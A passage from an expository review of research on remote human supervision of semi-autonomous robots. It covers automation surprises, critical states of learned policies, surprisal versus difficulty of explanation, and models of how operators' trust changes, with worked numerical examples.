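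The game made the operator's job easier in one way, because Marvin waited for the player's decision. A partly autonomous robot acts unless somebody stops it, so its operator may not discover that her knowledge is out of date until the robot is already in trouble.

Updates can also be part of a robot's everyday work. *MILE* (2025) describes a method for improving a robot's behaviour by learning from people's interventions. In a study, ten participants each watched three runs of the robot to gauge its abilities, then supervised it and intervened at will. Five runs with interventions provided the data for retraining. The method was also better than two alternatives at predicting when people would intervene. This retraining should bring the robot closer to what its operator wants, but each round also changes the robot she has just got to know. The researchers showed participants the retrained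 robot at the end of each round, which is a sensible precaution.

### The critical decisions of a learned policy

A robot stores its experience in its policy, the part of its software that turns what it senses into actions. An operator could in principle read a policy that engineers wrote as a set of rules, but a trained neural network is a huge collection of numbers she can't interpret. She can watch the robot work, but most of what she sees will be routine.

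Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed showing people only critical states, the situations in which the policy's choice matters a great deal. A self-driving car is in a critical state when the vehicle in front brakes hard, because it must slow down at once. On an empty highway, it makes little difference whether the car slows down slightly or drifts a little to the left.

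The researchers find critical states using numbers that many training methods already produce, which are estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in a given situation. They subtract the average estimate over all actions from the estimate for the best one, and call the situation critical if the difference exceeds a threshold. Suppose there are five possible actions and the threshold is 5. On the empty road, the estimates might be 10, 10, 9, 9 and 9. These average 9.4, so the difference is only 0.6 and the situation is not critical. Behind the braking vehicle, the estimates might be 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. These average 2.8, so the difference is 7.2 and the situation is critical.

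In their main experiment, Huang and colleagues trained two policies to steer a simulated car past slower traffic. The better one crashed about once in 700 time steps and the worse one about once in 640, so they were hard to tell apart by crash rate alone. But the worse policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one could handle. Sixty participants saw both policies. Some watched each policy drive for a minute, some saw what it did in random situations, and the rest saw what it did in ten critical ones. The researchers then showed participants pictures of traffic and asked how likely they were to take control.

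Only the participants who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one. They were also less inclined than the other groups to take over from either policy. This is desirable with the better policy, but it means that they also trusted the worse one more than the other groups did. Their ratings of trust in each policy showed the same trend as their decisions about control, but the difference was not statistically significant.

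An earlier experiment in the same paper used the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. Huang and colleagues showed 72 participants sets of critical states constructed with particular flaws. Participants clearly trusted a policy less after seeing it do the wrong thing at a critical moment. Their trust ratings did not fall significantly when the set left out a situation that should have been critical. This is a serious weakness because the method relies on the policy's own estimates. If a rescue robot did not learn in training that broken glass matters, glass won't appear among the critical states, and the operator has to notice that it is missing.

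In the Pong experiment, nearly half of the participants who saw the policy act correctly at critical moments still chose to take control in similar situations. This suggests that a person may want to be in charge at an important moment, and take over needlessly, even when she has just seen the robot handle a similar one. Taking control had no downside for participants, so the figure may overstate how often a busy operator would take over.

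### Robots run by foundation models

Since then, developers have begun to build general-purpose robots around large neural networks that take camera images and a spoken or written instruction and produce movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (March 2026) describes how engineers train these networks, called policies, on demonstrations by human operators, for example of folding clothes or making coffee. People may find these robots hard to predict even though the robots learn by copying people. The paper describes even the most capable policies as much less reliable than humans, and a person who has seen a robot fold a shirt neatly may be badly wrong about what it will do with a towel.

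In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined how people without robotics training interpret information about such robots. Their online study had 112 participants, 11 of whom they excluded, and used real results from 16 household tasks, such as moving a carrot from a sink to a plate. On average, the robots had succeeded in about two thirds of attempts. Before watching a video of each attempt, participants saw the robot's estimated success rate, a description of how it was likely to fail, the same information about a similar task, some combination of these, or nothing.

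Participants trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher, as experts would hope. Each kind of information also made them more likely to feel that they knew enough to judge the robot, though people who feel well informed can still predict incorrectly. Success rates had a larger effect on this feeling than descriptions of failure. The correlation between the amount of information and this feeling was fairly weak (0.265, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other).

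They also valued descriptions of failures highly, although developers report these less often than success rates. An operator who knows only that a robot drops one vase in five has to watch every attempt, but one who knows that it drops vases only when it grips them by the rim can check the grip and then turn to something else. The "estimates" in the study were real test results that the researchers presented as the robot's own predictions. A working robot would have to produce estimates for tasks it had never tried, and an operator who relied on poor ones could be worse off than one who had none.

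An operator may also form beliefs about how a robot learns. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, interviewed nine people who had watched a robot learn by trial and error, then ran a second study with 34. The interviewees made four kinds of inference, about the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. Beliefs about learning affect what an operator expects next. If she thinks one collision will teach the robot to avoid glass doors, she will relax at the next one, perhaps before the robot has learned to avoid it.

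As Reitter and colleagues said, nobody can read the reasons for a decision off a neural network, but some recent policies give an operator something to inspect. *GreenWAM* (2026) presents a policy that produces a short video of the expected result with each batch of movements. In one simulated task, the robot put some blocks in the wrong order, and the predicted video had shown this mistake. An operator who saw the video in time could have stopped the robot without knowing anything about its network. In another failure, in a scene with unfamiliar features such as new lighting or clutter, the video did not match what happened. If this pattern is common, the videos will be least reliable in unfamiliar places, where an operator needs them most.

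### Who the operator thinks is deciding

Some of the trouble between people and machines arises without any real difference in how they decide. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams in which participants believed one member was an AI, though a human expert secretly controlled it. The teams with the supposed AI performed worse overall, although the difference was not significant on easy tasks. The all-human teams also gained more from experience of working together.

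A person was making the supposed AI's decisions, so a nonhuman way of deciding can't explain the result. Participants may have watched their partner less closely or tried less hard to predict what it would do. This is a problem for the first step of the argument about surprise, because an operator might fail to anticipate even a robot that plans exactly as people do. However, the finding comes from teams sharing a control task, and a remote supervisor has a different job.

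### When a difference helps

If the robot and the operator always made the same choices, the robot would never surprise her, but she would also never catch its mistakes. Suppose each, working alone, picks the wrong one of two routes in 10 rooms out of 100. If their mistakes always coincide, they never disagree, and the robot takes the wrong route 10 times. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong in about 1 room (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They disagree in about 18 rooms, and the robot is right in half of those.

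These disagreements are useful only if the operator has a way to tell whether she or the robot is right. If she overrules the robot every time, she still makes her own 10 mistakes, and its planning contributes nothing. If she can check each disagreement and settle it correctly, only the one shared mistake remains. The checks also have to be quick enough that avoiding 9 mistakes is worth the time spent on 18 checks.

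At the wall, the operator can easily check the robot's choice, because the software can draw both routes with their lengths. She will see that hers is 6 metres longer and that the robot's route corrects her error. In a second experiment that Reitter and colleagues planned, the robot makes the errors. This low-performing robot drives around broken glass, which it could safely cross, and tries to drive through water, which it can't. An operator who knows the robot's real abilities can ignore the detour around the glass, which only wastes a little time, but should stop the robot before it reaches the water.

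Huang and colleagues offer a rule for when an operator should take over in such cases. If she thinks a situation is not critical, she can let the robot act on its own. She should also leave it alone in a critical situation if she has seen the policy treat similar situations as critical and act correctly. She should take over if the situation looks critical to her and the policy has shown no sign of having learned that it is. She uses her field experience to judge which situations are critical, and what she has seen of the policy to judge which of those the robot can handle.

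Under this rule, disagreeing with the robot's route does not by itself justify a takeover, and most detours that puzzle an operator would not qualify. The rule depends on her correctly remembering what the policy has learned. After a software update, she would have to review the policy's critical decisions again before relying on it.

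## What counts as a surprise

An operator can disagree with her robot without being surprised by it. If she has watched it swing wide around furniture for a month, she may still think the detours wasteful, but she expects them. The second step of the argument by Reitter and colleagues requires the robot's decision to surprise the operator, and whether it does depends on her expectations as much as on the robot.

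### A definition from the cockpit

Much of the research on this problem comes from aviation. In 1997 Sarter, Woods and Billings described automation surprises as situations in which an autoflight system surprises the crew by doing, or failing to do, something. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) illustrates the definition with questions that pilots ask, such as "What is it doing now?" For a robot, the equivalent is an action, or a failure to act, that the operator did not expect.

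Failures to act are harder to notice than unexpected actions. An aircraft that flies past the point where it should have begun its descent carries on as before, so the crew has to notice that the descent hasn't started. The operator of a search robot has the same difficulty if the robot drives past an open doorway without looking inside.

According to Woods and Sarter, the problem starts well before anyone is surprised. A pilot enters something wrong, or the system changes its own mode in response to earlier inputs and sensor readings, and the crew then misunderstands what the aircraft will do. Crews generally discover this from the aircraft's odd behavior rather than from their displays, and by then they may have too little time to recover.

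Surprise is most likely when the system acts without being told to just beforehand, the operator's mental model of it has gaps, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. Under management by exception, a robot routinely acts without an immediate instruction, and few operators have a complete mental model of their robot. Feedback is probably the easiest of the three for a designer to improve.

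### Surprise, error and confusion

A robot makes an error when its action doesn't suit the task. An error may or may not surprise the operator, and the same is true of an action that suits the task.

| | Correct behaviour | Mistaken behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | The robot follows the route on the operator's screen to the next room. | The robot gets stuck at a glass partition, as it has all week. |
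| **Unexpected** | The robot leaves its route because it has detected a gas leak. | The robot drives into deep water that its software has labelled as floor. |

The gas leak comes from a search-and-rescue scenario in Li and Zhang (2023), *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*. Only the robots can sense gas, so a robot may refuse an order to go to one building because it has found a danger in another, while the person who gave the order sees only that it refused.

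The operator's surprise is a useful warning when the robot drives into the water, but a false alarm when it heads for the gas leak. At the glass partition, she isn't surprised because she knew what was coming, but she still has to step in. Researchers therefore can't use the number of robot errors or operator takeovers as a count of surprises.

Expectancy violations theory, which psychologists first applied to encounters between people and later to machines, uses a similar grid. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes the theory as sorting events by whether they are expected and whether they are favourable. A correct action can still seem unfavourable to a remote operator. The detour around the broken glass was correct, but on her screen it looked like a waste of time.

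An operator makes a mode error when she gives a command that would be right if the system were in another mode. Suppose she sends a robot down a corridor to look for casualties, forgetting that she left it in a mapping mode that records only walls and doors. She makes the error when she sends the command, but she is surprised only when the robot drives past a person on the floor without stopping. If she is looking elsewhere at that moment, she has still made a mode error but is not surprised.

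Confusion may follow a surprise, but it doesn't have to. An operator may be surprised when her robot stops, then see the closed door in front of it and carry on a second later. She can also be confused without having been surprised, for example if she returns to a robot after ten minutes and doesn't know where it should be. Startle is more physical than surprise. The master's thesis *Understanding Humans to Better Understand Robots in a Joint-Task Environment* (Shaw, 2019) describes startle as a fast, brief reaction, such as a blink, and surprise as likely to change how a person understands the situation.

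A rare event does not necessarily surprise someone who expects it. Suppose a robot drives back to the stairwell whenever it loses radio contact, which happens about once a month. An operator who knows this rule and sees the signal drop will expect the robot to turn back. If she misses the drop, the same turn may surprise her even though she knows the rule.

### Surprise as improbability

Information theory offers a measure called surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a person gave to an event before it happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

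surprisal = −log₂(p)

An outcome's surprisal rises by one bit each time the probability the operator gave it halves. An outcome she gave a probability of 0.9 has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, one she gave 0.5 has 1 bit, and one she gave 0.05 has 4.3 bits.

The probability has to be the operator's own, given what she knows at the time. Suppose the robot turns back in 1 run out of 100, always because it has lost contact. An operator who hasn't seen the signal drop might give the turn a probability of 0.01, which makes the surprise 6.6 bits. If she has seen the drop, she might give it 0.95, and the surprise is only 0.07 bits.

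Surprisal suits the tool that Reitter and colleagues want to build, because software with a good model of the operator could calculate it before the robot moves. But the result depends on how the software divides up the possibilities. If a robot can cross an empty room by a thousand slightly different, equally likely paths, each has a probability of 0.001 and a surprisal of about 10 bits. The operator isn't surprised by any of them, because to her they are all the same path. The software would have to group paths as she does, perhaps into "straight across" and "along the wall".

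An operator may also learn nothing from an improbable event. If a robot picks at random which of eight identical offices to search first each morning, each choice has 3 bits of surprisal. But an operator who already knows that the choice is random has no reason to change her beliefs about the robot. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) lists several alternatives to surprisal, including Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an event changes a person's beliefs. In this example, the Bayesian surprise for her beliefs about the robot is zero.

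### Surprise as difficulty of explanation

In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, psychologists Meadhbh Foster and Mark Keane argue that people judge how surprising an event is by how much mental work they need to explain it. If a man finds that his wallet is missing from his pocket, he can quickly think of explanations, such as that someone stole it or that he left it on a shop counter. If he finds that his belt is missing from his jeans, he may struggle to think of any. Foster and Keane therefore expected people to find the missing belt more surprising.

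Foster and Keane tested the theory in eight experiments. In one, 40 students read 16 short stories and rated on a seven-point scale how surprised they would be by each outcome. One story ends with a woman losing her wallet, and another with a man who storms into his boss's office in a rage and hugs him. Across the experiments, how hard an outcome was to explain predicted surprise better than anything else Foster and Keane examined. Asking participants for several explanations of an outcome, instead of one, made it seem more surprising.

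That last result is hard to explain if surprise is only improbability, because the event in the story stayed the same. A defender of that view could reply that people who struggle to find a third explanation start to think the event less likely. Foster and Keane acknowledge that probability theories can often be extended to fit their results, but say that such theories would not have led to the experiments. Their participants were also imagining events in other people's lives, which is very different from watching a robot drive the wrong way.

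The two accounts can rank the same events differently. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 2% chance that the robot will stop halfway down a corridor and a 10% chance that it will skip a room it was supposed to search.

| | Robot stops in the corridor | Robot skips a room |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the operator gave it | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Surprisal | 5.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| What she can see | A fire door has just closed in front of it | An open door and an empty doorway |
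| Difficulty of explaining it | Very low | High |

The stop has higher surprisal than the skipped room, but the skipped room is more surprising on Foster and Keane's account because the closed door explains the stop at once. A tool that reacted only to improbable actions would alert the operator to a door she can already see, and it might not report the skipped room if its threshold were 4 bits.

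People are also more likely to want an explanation when they are more surprised. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), participants saw a still picture of a household robot in a kitchen, rated their surprise at its behaviour from 1 to 5, and said whether they wanted it to explain its action. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by about 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. This fits Foster and Keane's account, but it doesn't rule out the other account, since people may want reasons for events just because they are improbable.

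### A robot that turned for home

Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, staged an automation surprise with a real robot. They recruited 13 staff members from a French aerospace institute, all of whom had operated robots before. Each participant sat in a closed room in front of a screen showing the robot's video, a map, and the robot's mode, current task and battery status.

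The robot drove itself to an outdoor search area and looked for a black metal target with a short message on each side. The participant then took over with a joystick to read the messages, which meant bringing the camera within 1.5 metres of the target. While the participant was doing this, an experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot started returning to base by the shortest route.

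On the screen, the battery icon turned orange with a "Low battery" message, the mode indicator flashed twice as it changed to "Supervised", and the current task became "Back to base". The participants had good reason to recognise these signs, because the researchers had told them that the robot would go home if its battery ran low and that they should let it go. Each participant had practised this once, and the researchers had checked that they understood it.

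Nine of the 13 nevertheless kept trying to read the target. Moving the joystick gave them control, but whenever they let go, the robot rolled away towards base, so they took over again. Afterwards they said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had noticed none of the changes on the screen, although they'd had 50 seconds to do so. The other four noticed the low battery quickly and let the robot leave.

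| During the low-battery event | Nine who kept driving | Four who let the robot go |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the battery display | None | All |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 95% | 82% |
| Average number of screen areas viewed | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Heart rate above resting level | 16.8 beats a minute | 3.2 beats a minute |

Dehais and colleagues conclude that the conflict with the robot put the nine under stress and narrowed their attention. But the four who let the robot go had looked at more of the screen from the start of the mission, and their heart rates were already lower before the battery event. Narrow attention may therefore have caused the surprise as well as resulted from it. The comparison during the event is also uneven, because the four had stopped driving, and handing a difficult task to the robot would leave anyone calmer and freer to look around.

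The sample was small, as the researchers acknowledge. Nine of the 13 operators misunderstood, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 42% to 87% for the share of such operators who would. The researchers also tested only one kind of event, timed to catch people at the busiest moment. The experiment shows that experienced operators can miss a warning they have practised responding to, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

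It is still an unusually clear example of unexpected but correct behaviour. The robot did what the researchers had said it would do, and the reason was on the screen. The nine participants knew the rule but didn't know that it now applied. In a related study, *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay report some success with "cognitive countermeasures", which briefly replace the display an operator is staring at with an explicit message.

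### How often pilots are surprised

Some of the few figures on surprise in routine work come from airline pilots. In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts (2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experiences about three automation surprises a year. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as a wrong altitude. They estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report only once every one to three years.

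*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017), a second paper on the same survey, gives a median of 28 flights a month for these pilots, so three surprises a year would be about one in every 110 flights. Of the 180 pilots who described their most recent surprise, only one reported that it had led to damage. Most pilots (89%) had noticed the problem themselves, while an alerting system had warned 7%. This fits Woods and Sarter's observation that crews usually discover their misunderstanding from what the aircraft does.

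The survey does not show how many surprises occurred when the automation was behaving correctly, which is the kind that matters most to Reitter and colleagues. Pilots could tick several causes, and 63% ticked "system malfunction". De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these answers as misunderstandings by the pilots, because aircraft systems are highly reliable. They may be right, but they could not check from the questionnaire what the systems had done.

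One pilot had seen an aircraft turn back towards the start of an approach after the crew reprogrammed it, and wrote that the reason was clear but the turn was still surprising for a fraction of a second. Perhaps both accounts of surprise apply, and an event's improbability causes the initial surprise while the difficulty of explaining it determines how long the surprise lasts.

These figures depend on what volunteers remembered. The questionnaire asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", so they may have left out surprises too small to remember. Incident reports are also biased, because pilots write them when something has gone noticeably wrong. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed such reports and found many causes, including faults in sensors and displays, weather and air traffic control. Inappropriate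 actions by pilots contributed to a large proportion of the events.

The pilots' rate of three surprises a year probably doesn't apply to robot operators. Airline pilots train for years on certified systems and fly familiar kinds of route, usually with a colleague beside them. A rescue robot's operator may be looking through a narrow camera at a building that nobody on the team has entered. De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience and in more complex flight-control modes, which also suggests a higher rate for robot operators. The team behind the rover Zoë had about four common-ground problems a day, though not all of those were surprises. The consequences may often be milder, because a puzzled operator can usually stop a ground robot to think.

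### When a difference surprises nobody

Reitter and colleagues claim only that differences make some of a robot's decisions surprising. The nine participants who fought their robot for the joystick make that plausible. It is harder to say how often a difference leads to a surprise, because several other things have to happen first.

The operator needs an expectation for the robot to violate, but she need not have formed it beforehand. If she has never seen the robot enter a stairwell, she may have no view on whether it will go up or down, and neither choice will surprise her. However, Foster and Keane point out that people can be surprised by an event about which they had no prior expectation. The man with the missing belt had not been predicting that it would stay on. People may think of the normal outcome only after something else has happened, so an operator might be surprised to see her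 robot climb the stairs backwards even if she had never considered how it would climb them.

Expectations also depend on how capable a robot appears. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) studied how people respond to robots that share their escape route in an emergency. People found it calming when a robot moved out of the way into a niche in the wall. A robot that moved purposefully but ignored the niche seemed to violate their expectations, but one that froze did not. The researchers suggest that people had expected little of the frozen robot in the first place. They arrived at this interpretation after the fact, and the people in the study were standing near the robots, not supervising them. If it also holds for remote operators, the same omission could become more surprising as robots improve.

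The operator also has to be watching. Someone looking after five robots will miss much of what each one does. A detour she doesn't see won't surprise her at the time, though she may discover it later when the robot turns up in the wrong room. Robotaxi assistants see a car only when it asks for help, so what it does between requests can't surprise them. But watching one part of the screen too closely can make surprise more likely. In the low-battery experiment, the nine saw the robot leave but missed the reason because they were concentrating on the video.

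Finally, the operator must be unaware of the difference, or at least unaware that it matters at that moment. The low-battery experiment shows why telling her about the difference in advance may not be enough, since she also has to remember it when it matters.

Together, these conditions can make surprises much rarer than differences in information. Suppose a robot makes 100 decisions using information its operator lacks. She would have expected the same action in 80 of them. She is watching during 10 of the other 20 and can guess the reason for 5 of those, which leaves 5 surprises. Better feedback might let her guess the reason every time, but the robot would still have information she lacks in all 100 cases.

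### Measuring surprise in robot operators

Recent studies of remote supervision have mostly recorded when people intervene, and no one seems to have measured surprise in robot operators directly. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored difficult terrain. The researchers had recorded its movements in advance, so every participant saw the same behaviour until they intervened. This let the researchers compare how close the robot got to a planned failure before people with different levels of expertise intervened.

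*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) used a real four-legged robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. Participants monitored its outdoor exploration, responded to its alerts, placed waypoints to help it recover, and checked its object labels. This is closer to real supervision because the operator has other work to do, which also affects what can surprise her.

When an operator intervenes is a poor measure of surprise. An expert may step in early because she expected the failure, while a surprised novice may wait to see what the robot does. *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior* (John et al., 2024) studied people's reactions more directly, during physical collaboration with a robot under different levels of mental workload. However, a person working beside a robot can see and feel much that a remote operator can't.

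Researchers could use recorded runs to test directly whether surprisal or difficulty of explanation better predicts a remote operator's surprise. They could pause the recording just before the robot turns and ask the operator where she expects it to go and how sure she is. Her answer would give the surprisal of the turn. After playing the turn, they could ask how surprised she was and time how long she took to suggest a reason for it, which would indicate how hard the turn was to explain.

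## What surprise does to trust

When a robot surprises its operator, she may trust it less, trust it more once she learns why it acted as it did, or soon forget the surprise. Reitter and colleagues expect her to trust it less, and the rest of their argument depends on this.

Researchers have studied trust in machines since the 1980s and have plenty of evidence on what lowers it. But most of that evidence concerns machines that failed, unlike the robot that went around the broken glass.

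### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is the act of leaving the task to the machine. The two often go together, but an operator may trust her robot and still drive it herself because setting up its autonomous mode would take longer than the job. She may also distrust it but let it run on its own because another robot needs her attention more.

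Some researchers define trust as a willingness to rely on someone, or even as the vulnerable position a person is in after relying on them. Lee and See avoid these definitions because such definitions mix trust with other influences on behaviour, such as workload and the operator's confidence in her own skill. The distinction also matters for the argument about surprise. If trust simply meant leaving the robot alone, operators who lost trust would intervene more by definition, and there would be nothing to test. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) measured trust and reliance separately. They surveyed people about their trust in an autonomous robot they were supervising, and gave them a task of their own to see how willing they were to carry on with it while the robot worked.

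Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

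An operator can be right on average and still badly calibrated. Say a robot gets through 95% of ordinary offices without help but only 55% of rooms with glass partitions, and one room in five has glass. It then gets through 87% of all rooms (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 55). An operator who expects 87% everywhere trusts the robot slightly too little in ordinary offices and far too much in rooms with glass. Lee and See call this poor resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also want trust to be specific, so that the operator can doubt the robot's vision near glass while still relying on its route planning.

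A loss of trust is therefore not always harmful. If a surprise in a glass-walled room lowers this operator's expectation for such rooms from 87% to 60%, her trust becomes better calibrated. The argument holds only if trust falls below what the robot's reliability justifies, or if the loss spreads from one function to the whole machine, as seems to have happened in the office building.

### The trust an operator brings with her

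Some of an operator's trust forms before she uses the robot. Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, use Merritt and Ilgen's (2008) distinction between dispositional and history-based trust. Dispositional trust is how someone feels about a system before using it, and comes from sources such as films, news and other people's opinions. History-based trust comes from working with the system, and Wright and colleagues list its four components as competence, predictability, reliability and faith.

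The evidence Lee and See review suggests that trusting people are not careless supervisors. In one experiment, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. Similarly, research on trust between people has found that more trusting people are better at predicting who deserves trust. Lee and See tentatively suggest that more trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

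Hearsay also affects trust. False alarms make people slower to respond to warnings, but Lee and See describe an experiment in which gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

A person's disposition to trust matters most in ambiguous situations and less as people gain experience of each other. An unexplained surprise is ambiguous, so disposition may matter more again even after an operator has worked with a robot for weeks. Two operators who have watched the same runs might then disagree, one assuming that the robot has found something and the other that it has broken down.

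### How a surprise could lower trust

Lee and See sort the information on which people base trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. An operator can infer one from another. For example, after a month of good routes, an operator might conclude that the planning software must be sound.

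The robot's performance was fine when it detoured around the glass, since it reached the next room undamaged, and its purpose had not changed. But the operator thought its process was to take the shortest safe route, and what she saw did not fit. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when a person's inferences are inconsistent with what she observes, which can happen without the machine making an error.

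Lee and See also argue that trust depends partly on an emotional response when implicit expectations are met or violated. People don't calculate the odds each time they decide whether to rely on something. Lee and See think feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. If so, an operator who learns about the glass ten minutes later may accept that the robot was right and still feel uneasy about it. Much of the evidence for this part of their account comes from people dealing with each other or from gambling tasks, so it makes the third premise plausible without showing that it holds for robots.

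This account also suggests which operators are most at risk of losing trust. Trust tends to be stable when it has several foundations, but can be volatile when it has only one. An operator who trusts her robot only because it has always gone where she expected may lose that trust at the first detour, whereas one who also knows how it plans still has a reason to trust it.

### How trust changes over time

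Many models of how trust changes build on an experiment by Lee and Moray (1992). Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The experimenters sometimes made a pump faulty. Trust grew with practice, fell when the pump failed and then recovered gradually.

Lee and Moray described these changes with a time-series model, which predicts trust after each run from recent events and from its own previous value. It has this form:

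T(t) = a·T(t−1) + b·P(t) + c·P(t−1) + d·F(t) + e·F(t−1) + error

T(t) is trust after run t, P is how well the plant performed, and F is the size of any fault. The coefficient d is negative because a fault lowers trust. The coefficient a determines how much of the old trust carries over.

In a simplified model with invented numbers, trust on a ten-point scale carries over 60% of its previous value, gains 3.2 points for steady good performance, and loses 2 points if there has been a fault. Without faults, trust settles at 8.

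| Run | Fault? | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 8.0 |
| 2 | Yes | 6.0 |
| 3 | No | 6.8 |
| 4 | No | 7.3 |
| 5 | No | 7.6 |

One fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and trust stays somewhat lower for several runs afterwards, even though the machine is working perfectly again. If every run had a fault, trust would fall to 3.

Lee and Moray's equation has no term for surprise. Reitter and colleagues in effect claim that it should have one, with a negative coefficient, so that trust falls after an unexpected action even when there is no fault (F = 0). Estimating that coefficient would require surprises that are not also faults.

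More recent models often treat trust as a hidden state that researchers infer from what people do. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had people supervise a simulated robot arm as it collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to pick up an object or ask for help, and the supervisor could let it try or interrupt and do the job with a joystick. In the model, trust is either high or low, and the probability that it is high changes after each attempt:

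new probability = h × old probability + l × (1 − old probability)

Here h is the chance that high trust stays high after a given kind of experience, and l is the chance that low trust becomes high. If h is 0.6 and l is 0.1 after a bad experience, a supervisor's chance of high trust falls from 80% to 50% (0.48 + 0.02). If h is 0.95 and l is 0.2 after a good one, the next success raises it only to 57.5%. These values are made up, but the researchers estimated the real ones from participants' behaviour, and the resulting trust levels agreed with what participants reported in surveys.

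Mangalindan and colleagues' definition of a bad experience is also relevant to surprise. It includes failed attempts and requests for help with easy objects, because people expect the robot to manage those objects alone. A request for help with a hard object counts as a good experience. The robot does the same thing in both cases, but the labels differ because of what the supervisor had reason to expect. The researchers chose these labels in advance, so the labels are not evidence about surprise. However, their estimates suggest that asking for help with hard objects can raise trust.

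The model also counts every interruption as a bad experience, even if the robot would have succeeded, because the supervisor interrupted thinking it would fail. A supervisor in this model can therefore lose trust in a good robot by interrupting it needlessly.

Trust also seems to fall more easily than it rises. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites evidence that a bad experience lowers trust by more than an equally good one raises it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of people were willing to give a robot another try after one failure, but only 63% after two. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, point out that robots often fail repeatedly, but researchers have mostly studied single failures. They examined how the type and order of failures affect people's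 perceptions, and whether it matters that the robot shows awareness of its failures.

### When in a run a robot fails

*Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) comes closer than most studies to the situation of a remote operator. Participants drove a robot through difficult scenarios that forced them to use its autonomy, which the researchers made unreliable during different parts of the run. The drops in reliability changed participants' trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how well they thought they had done. In a regression analysis, however, their trust was tied more strongly to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

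An operator's trust may not depend only on what the robot does. Someone who steers badly through a narrow doorway may trust the robot less afterwards, even though she was the one driving, and someone who has had a good run may credit the robot with her own success.

Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, tracked people's trust throughout a run and found that asking about it only at the end misses much of how it changes. Participants had to follow the correct path without hitting anything, finish quickly and do secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did. The researchers plotted each person's trust during the run and measured the area under the curve. If two operators both finish with the trust they began with, but one distrusted the robot for half the run, her area is smaller.

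Early drops in reliability affected trust during the run differently from drops in the middle or near the end, but the usual questionnaire after the run did not show the early loss. Trust also had inertia, so it did not simply rise and fall with reliability. For the argument about surprise, trust during the run is the relevant measure, because that is when the operator decides whether to step in. A surprise in the first room could lower her trust for a dozen rooms without showing up in a questionnaire at the end of the day.

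The samples were small. Yanco, one of the researchers, reports in *Designing Robots for Humans* that 12 people took part in the experiment without feedback on the robot's confidence and 16 in the one with it. Participants who got feedback trusted the robot no more or less, but they took control at different times and had more work. Those without feedback were 37 years old on average and those with it 22, so a comparison between them may partly reflect age. Still, the finding that people change how they use a robot without trusting it any more or less is a reason for caution about the next step of the argument, that operators take over because they have lost trust.

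### Errors that look easy to avoid

Two experiments with decision aids come closer to testing surprise, although neither involved a robot. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people look for targets with an automated aid. The aid missed easy targets for one group and difficult ones for another. The first group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where its help would have been useful, and they performed worse overall as a result.

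Both groups' aids failed, but missing an easy target is probably more surprising, because people expect a machine that can find a hidden target to find an obvious one too. This is a reasonable expectation of a person, since someone who can't add is unlikely to be good at algebra, but it is often wrong for machines. The rescue robot that mistook a coat for a person could have been measuring the distance to the chair to within a centimetre at the same moment.

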